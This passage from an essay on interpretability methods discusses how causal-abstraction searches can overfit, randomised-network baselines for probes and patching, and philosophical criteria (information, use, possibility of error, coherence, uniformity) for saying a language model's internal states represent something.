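Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, replies that a subspace that tracks a correlated variable can still represent the variable the experimenter named. Neurons in the first visual area of the brain respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their signals as information about objects. Likewise, a subspace that tracks a correlated variable carries some information about the named one. This is a fair defence of probing, but it does not justify the label if later layers use the correlated variable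 when the two differ, which the verdict donors would reveal.

### A search that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible function may replace the rotation that DAS learns. They proved that such a function can then match any network to any algorithm for its task, with every swap giving the output that the algorithm predicts. The theorem has five assumptions:

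1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different states.
3. At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network's units can be grouped in an order that matches the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. Because each state belongs to only one input, a sufficiently complicated function can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input, computes the value of the algorithm's variable and writes that value into the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the function's inverse chooses a state that makes the remaining layers produce the required answer. The experimenter then attributes to the network a computation that the function performs.

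*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a small circuit that shows how a reversible recoding can recover a value the circuit does not store. The task is the earlier one with two pairs of items, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. If 1 stands for a match or a True answer, and −1 for a mismatch or a False one, the answer is the product of the two pairs' values. If a circuit stores only the first pair's value and the final answer, the second pair's value can be recovered by multiplying the two stored numbers.

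For example, suppose the receiver's first pair matches and its second does not, which the circuit stores as (1, −1). In the donor, only the second pair matches, which the circuit stores as (−1, −1). The recoding multiplies the two numbers to get the second pair's value, which is −1 for the receiver and 1 for the donor. Copying the donor's 1 into the receiver and reversing the recoding gives (1, 1). The answer becomes True, as it would under an algorithm that compares each pair separately, even though the circuit has no separate place for the second pair's value.

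This recoding multiplies two coordinates, which no rotation can do. Patching along a single direction could at most move the answer coordinate from −1 to 0 here. Restricting the map therefore excludes this false match.

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked what makes a physical system compute something. Early accounts required only that there be some mapping under which the system's changes follow the steps of the computation. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many that this requirement was too lax. Geiger and colleagues warn that lax mappings also allow too many claims about representation. They think the question is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

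Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in practice. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and tried to match Pythia language models to an algorithm for the indirect-object task. The algorithm has one internal variable, the order of the names. Of the trained models, only the 160M and 410M had learned the task, but the search perfectly matched the algorithm to randomly initialized models of every size. For the 410M model, the most flexible map gave near-perfect interchange accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. In a small network for the two-pairs task, the most complex map exceeded 80% interchange accuracy even when the network's weights were random.

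The searches did not fit every algorithm. One algorithm for the two-pairs task copies the first item and then computes the answer, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small to fit it. The theorem guarantees that a match exists, but a practical search may not find it.

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. Steele and colleagues give this reply in defense of their study of mental contexts, and add that they count only the margin by which a learned subspace beats random subspaces and a baseline for leakage. Some evidence suggests that the restriction helps. In the 410M Pythia model, accuracy with linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training, instead of being perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formalize the intuition.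 Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

Linear maps are also more flexible than they sound. Choosing a subspace of rank 8 in a state with 4,096 numbers means setting 8 × (4,096 − 8) = 32,704 free parameters, usually with a few hundred or a few thousand training pairs. Yet if a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear search may miss it, while a search with unrestricted maps will find it anywhere. The dilemma in the title is that there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow between these extremes.

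Testing on new inputs helps with both linear and non-linear maps, because a lookup table has no entries for them. In the indirect-object task, the maps learned by Sutter and colleagues generalised to unseen sentences that reused the training names, but failed when the test set used different names. Splitting the data by content is therefore much more informative than splitting it by sentence. For the cup, this means training the colour subspace on blue and red and testing it on green and yellow, in both conditions.

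### Networks that computed nothing relevant

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it tested a great many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and DAS-like methods have all produced such explanations for networks with random weights.

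Its remedy is a hypothesis test. The experimenter applies the whole method to the trained network and to B randomised versions of it, and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Suppose DAS changes 90% of answers in the trained network. If no randomised network reaches 90%, the result just passes the conventional threshold of 0.05. If two reach it, p is 3/21, or 0.14, and the result might come from the method alone.

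For this test, the experimenter needs to repeat the complete search on the randomised networks. A random subspace of equal rank in the trained network is not a substitute, because it shows only what an arbitrary subspace does, whereas the experimenter optimised the subspace under test.

The paper's probe results depend considerably on the choice of baseline. On film reviews, probes at every layer of BERT identified the sentiment far better than guessing, but none were statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from that baseline. In Pythia-160M, the word vectors that enter the first layer already explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates of named places. After passing through random layers, the states still explained about 38%, though the trained model's final layers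 did clearly better. Much of the information a probe reads is thus already in the words and survives random layers. The perfect separation of belief from reality at the colour word needs the same comparison, since even random attention would carry some trace of "believes" to that position.

Besides randomising all the weights, the experimenter can reset a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, rotate the states at random or use a checkpoint from early in training. Each comparison tests something different. For the cup experiment, a partly trained model that already writes grammatical sentences but cannot yet track beliefs would be a more demanding comparison than a random one.

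Passing the test does little to show which variable a subspace encodes. A subspace for the model's verdict would probably beat every randomised network, because the trained model does produce verdicts. The paper calls the comparison a low bar, but considers it a more serious problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same results equally well, so that two algorithms may both have high interchange accuracy. It therefore recommends that researchers state which interventions an explanation should predict, which explanations they considered and how they measured error, and that they report every explanation that survives. For example, if all the texts have two colours, researchers should label the subspace "Anna's belief or the unreal colour", because the results fit both.

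### What philosophers require of a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. As Yetman reports them, they are:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Possibility of error: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

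The last criterion, that a representation can be wrong, separates representing from merely carrying information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that information in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense is factive, so nothing can carry the information that there is a fire unless there is one. We can describe a wrong arithmetic verdict as the result of a mistaken estimate only if representations can be wrong.

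Yetman rejects the criterion because, in his view, misrepresentation alone explains nothing. A driver who stays on the highways can get around Toronto with a map that shows only the highways correctly, and a driver who always holds an accurate map upside down will reliably fail. He instead requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. If a model represents the cup's colour, that should help explain its answers to many questions about the cup.

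An experiment by Nanda and colleagues, which Yetman discusses, meets this demand unusually well. They studied a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe could read whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece, or held the opponent's. When the researchers edited the network's internal state to change the owner of one piece, its predicted moves became consistent with the altered board. The legal moves depend on the rules and the other pieces, so a subspace that only prepared one output would not produce this pattern.

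Yetman discusses two complications. The first, which he takes from Harding, is that one vehicle (an internal state) can carry several contents, so if performance drops after an edit, any of them may be responsible. Harding controls for this by checking that probes for other properties make nearly the same predictions after the edit. This shows that the other information is still readable, but not that the network can still use it, so measuring a second readout is a stronger check. The second complication is that causes can be overdetermined. A subspace, like one of Khemais's three redundant carriers, can contribute to an answer that stays the same when the subspace is removed.

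Herrmann and Levinstein set stricter conditions for belief. Theirs concern what the model itself takes to be true, which is a different matter from how it represents Anna's belief. They apply to a supposed truth subspace like the arithmetic one, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
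- Coherence: it respects logic and gives the same result when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding it works across subjects.
- Use: the model tends to use it, in the role of a belief, to determine its output.

An experimenter needs items that the model should get right to test accuracy, and items that it gets wrong to rule out that the subspace represents the model's verdict rather than truth. A chance score on the second set does not by itself violate the accuracy condition. Coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent representation should still treat "odd or even" as true. Coherence is too weak a test on its own, because "believed by most Westerners" is about as coherent a property as truth.

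Ablation and patching address these criteria very unevenly.

| Criterion | What ablation adds | What patching adds | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Something in the subspace matters | The difference between donor and receiver matters | Items on which rival variables differ |
| Use | The intact run depends on the subspace | The output follows the copied value | Evidence that ordinary runs use the same route, not a dormant one |
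| Possibility of error | Nothing | The output follows a value that is wrong for the receiver's text | The model's own mistakes |
| Accuracy | Nothing | Nothing | A decoder and items with known answers |
| Coherence | Nothing | A test, if the donors include rewordings and negations | Logical combinations of sentences |
| Uniformity | A test, if the same removal has the same effect across subjects | A test, through cross-condition transfer | A wide range of subjects |

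Uniformity is the criterion closest to the question of whether a format is shared. If a direction reverses its sign between subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as a different way of decoding. By that standard, Gemma's rotated codes for numbers in text and images would not be uniform.

The possibility of error is the criterion researchers could most easily add to existing studies. In Steele and colleagues' removal experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 60% of the belief questions correctly before any edit. For the questions it got wrong, an experimenter could check whether the router's coordinates resemble those of a question about reality. If they do, and replacing them with coordinates from a correctly answered belief question corrects the answer, it is reasonable to say that the subspace misrepresented which question the model had to answer. If the coordinates already look like those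 of a belief question, the mistake arose elsewhere.
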